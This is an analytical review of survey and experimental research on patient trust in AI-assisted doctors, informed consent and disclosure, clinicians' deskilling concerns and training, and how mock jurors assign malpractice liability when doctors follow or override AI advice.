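Disclosure usually lowers trust a little. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions mentioned that the doctor used AI. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 with no mention of AI, 3.32 with AI for administration and 3.16 with AI for diagnosis. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic.

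A doctor who mentions AI in an advertisement can seem to be boasting about it. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* describes an experiment with 1,762 participants that used a plainer description of a doctor. Trust and intention to seek help were lower when the doctor used AI and highest when the doctor avoided it. The example of AI was ChatGPT, and people might react differently to a tool that a regulator had reviewed.

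Trust in a doctor also depends on how the doctor uses AI. In two German experiments, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine four visits to an eye clinic (*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*). In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features of the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor judged the images first, it lowered trust by only about 0.18 points.

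Participants explained that they worried about doctors relying too much on the AI. The safeguard they preferred helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice but did not help people classify heart sounds, so it may reassure patients more than these results justify. The samples were also mostly female and young, with an average age of about 25.

Lower trust does not necessarily lead patients to reject treatment. In the first German experiment, the type of AI made no significant difference to whether people would follow the doctor's advice. Rossi and colleagues compared doctors working alone, with a simple risk calculator and with AI. Based on their estimates, people's odds of trusting a recommendation were more than 50% lower when the doctor used AI than when the doctor worked alone, but their odds of intending to follow it were only about 5% lower. The medical situation affected people's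 intentions far more.

All these participants were imagining their care, and a frightened patient might behave differently. Messages between patients and clinicians come closer to ordinary use. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found that 1,455 respondents preferred replies written by AI to those written by people, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Respondents were less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply, though satisfaction stayed above 75%. The higher satisfaction without disclosure is a poor reason for hospitals to conceal AI authorship, because it depends on patients not knowing something they want to know.

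### Do patients understand what they hear?

The German experiments unintentionally tested participants' understanding. After reading the four descriptions, participants had to say from memory how the doctor had used AI. In the first experiment, 95 of the 584 people who passed the checks for speed and attention got this wrong. In the second, which also asked whether the doctor had judged first, 189 of 759 answered incorrectly. The researchers deliberately kept the wording subtle, but a notice on a clinic form may be no more prominent.

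Patients' own reports of how well they understand are less useful. Patients in the study by Zhu and colleagues said they understood the labels well, but this does not show that they could explain what the accuracy figures meant. In a Pew survey, 16% of Americans said a provider had used AI in their care, and only 22% of that group said they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Another 46% of the full sample did not know whether anyone had used AI in their care.

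A warning can also fail to affect a decision. Bracic and colleagues told some participants that the AI's training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people. Participants were no less likely to choose a visit that used this AI than one with no information about the training data. Perhaps they assumed the data were similarly skewed when they were told nothing, or did not realise that such data could make the AI less accurate for other patients. A notice about training data would need to specify which patients' diagnoses are less reliable, and by how much.

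People can be less willing to consent after a fuller explanation. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, reports that 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation and 55.3% after one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Much of the consent to the brief explanation therefore seems to have depended on what it left out. Note-taking is rarely as dangerous as diagnosis, but the same problem would arise with a mammography form that mentioned "AI assistance" without disclosing that the tool misses some cancers.

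### Why a wish for notice does not settle consent

These surveys are good evidence for telling patients about AI but weaker evidence for requiring their permission, because many people want to be told without also wanting to be asked. The 21 patient advisers in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* strongly agreed that patients should be informed, averaging 4.48 out of 5, but were close to neutral on whether patients needed a way to opt out, at 3.33.

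Some patients don't want to be told when AI is used. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber whose choice of tools doesn't interest the customer. Another wanted to know because AI might have influenced the doctor's opinion. An interviewee in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought people should have a choice while AI was being tested but not once it had been shown to work.

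It can also be unwise to give people a power that most of them want. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a participant asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture, and what they should do if the patient insisted on a worse one. Comparing AI to sutures works for a well-tested tool that the doctor can judge, but less well for software that in effect makes the diagnosis, because the choice of suture does not affect whether the patient needs an operation.

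Doctors can still have a duty to inform patients who show little interest in being told. Pew found that 86% of white adults but only 64% of Black adults wanted to be told about AI in diagnosis. Cohen's example of a mammography system trained on too few African-American women suggests that Black patients may sometimes have more reason to be told. If doctors had to inform only the groups that said in surveys that they wanted to know, they could leave out the people most at risk from the tool's errors.

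The legal question is also narrower than the one most pollsters ask. They ask whether people want to know about AI, while the patient-based test concerns the decision to accept treatment. The experiments suggest that accuracy and a doctor's involvement affect that decision more than the use of AI alone. A notice that mentions only AI would satisfy most of the people Pew surveyed but omit the information most likely to change their decision.

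### How worried are clinicians about losing skills?

In a US survey in March 2026, 70% of 152 nurses and 77% of 203 doctors said they were concerned about deskilling. The polling firm Ipsos conducted the survey for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). With samples that small, the difference between the two professions could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians use to check AI answers, so it benefits from doubts about AI.

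Lenharo described these people as worried about losing their own skills, but the question printed in the report, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", does not specify whose skills.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), physicians rated their concern about skill loss from 1 to 5. For medical students and residents, 70% chose 4 or 5, compared with 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. Including those with mild concern, 88% were worried about skill loss. A journalist could report any of these figures as the share of physicians who fear deskilling.

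Trainees may actually be at greater risk, because they have not yet learned the skills that experienced doctors could lose. But physicians may also find it easier to imagine decline in other people. Neither survey measured anyone's skill, and the field studies of skill loss conflict, so the level of worry is not evidence of how much skill clinicians have lost.

### Knowing a tool's limits

AI training is common but limited. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 46% of nurses had received no training on using AI at work.

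Policies are harder to find than training. Only 27% of the clinicians in Wolters Kluwer's survey knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation. Of those, 22% said it set out the responsibilities of clinicians and of AI tools, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. Some of the others may work under a policy they do not know about, but a nurse cannot cite such a policy to defend overriding an AI tool.

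In the same survey, however, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77% said they verified AI output. According to EMARKETER, 83% of nurses who use AI said its answers were rarely or only sometimes accurate enough to use unchecked.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, compared clinicians' stated trust in AI recommendations with whether they followed them. They gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, 11 of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct.

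They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. By the break-even formula, reviewers with these rates would remove more errors than they added only if the AI was wrong in more than about a quarter of cases, even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one.

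The sample was small, came from an online panel, and included people with unverified professional licences. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Still, the experiment's results are consistent with Vinas and colleagues' finding that physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how far they followed its false labels.

### Freedom to disagree

In the 2026 survey reported in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 40% of nurses said they had no meaningful input into how their workplace selected and deployed AI, and another 41% were unsure. Only 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care.

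These figures do not show that managers pressure nurses to comply. Whether nurses helped choose an alarm does not tell us whether they can dismiss it without fear of a reprimand. A more informative survey would ask nurses whether they had gone against AI advice in the past month, whether anyone had criticised them for it, and whether they had ever followed advice they thought was wrong.

Employers can influence whether staff override AI advice, even without giving an order. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, employers' interests shaped these decisions. The tasks were hiring and lending, where mistakes can be unjust but are rarely fatal. A radiologist might similarly consider the hospital's interest in short waiting lists, though a duty to the patient and the fear of a lawsuit could counter that influence.

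That fear is prominent among physicians. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist asked of AI-supported recommendations, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey ranked regulatory changes by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. On average, they ranked clear liability rules highest and new requirements on patient consent and disclosure lowest. The question was about adoption, so the ranking does not mean that physicians oppose telling patients about the use of AI.

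### How mock jurors judge overrides

Experiments with mock jurors give psychiatrists some reason to worry. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

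| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Doctor followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Doctor rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Doctor followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Doctor rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The German physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas US courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

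Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants judged doctors about equally whether they accepted or rejected advice to depart from standard care. But the doctors who accepted this advice gave a nonstandard dose, while those who rejected it gave the standard one. When doctors gave the same dose, US participants rated them 0.42 points more reasonable if the AI had supported it, whether or not the dose was standard.

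Radiologists face a similar penalty when they miss something that AI flagged. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

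These results give doctors a reason to agree with the AI whatever its result. If the AI flags a problem, dismissing the finding is legally risky, while ordering another scan usually isn't. If it finds nothing, a radiologist who also finds nothing can cite the AI's result in their defense. This incentive discourages doctors from overriding the AI even when they have good reason to, and it adds to the needless recalls that human review is partly meant to prevent.

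Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong weakens the incentive. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed the AI had flagged fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When both had missed the bleed, telling jurors the rate of wrong all-clears reduced the share from a half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A hospital that measures its tool's error rates could therefore use them to defend its staff as well as to train them. The rates could also count against a radiologist who dismissed an alarm from a tool that was almost always right.

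The radiologist's workflow can also affect blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after.

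Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer, and left each practice to weigh the time against the legal protection. AJMC also notes that the experiment did not cover cases in which the AI misses the abnormality. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, so a hospital that adopted the second reading could win more lawsuits without catching more bleeds.
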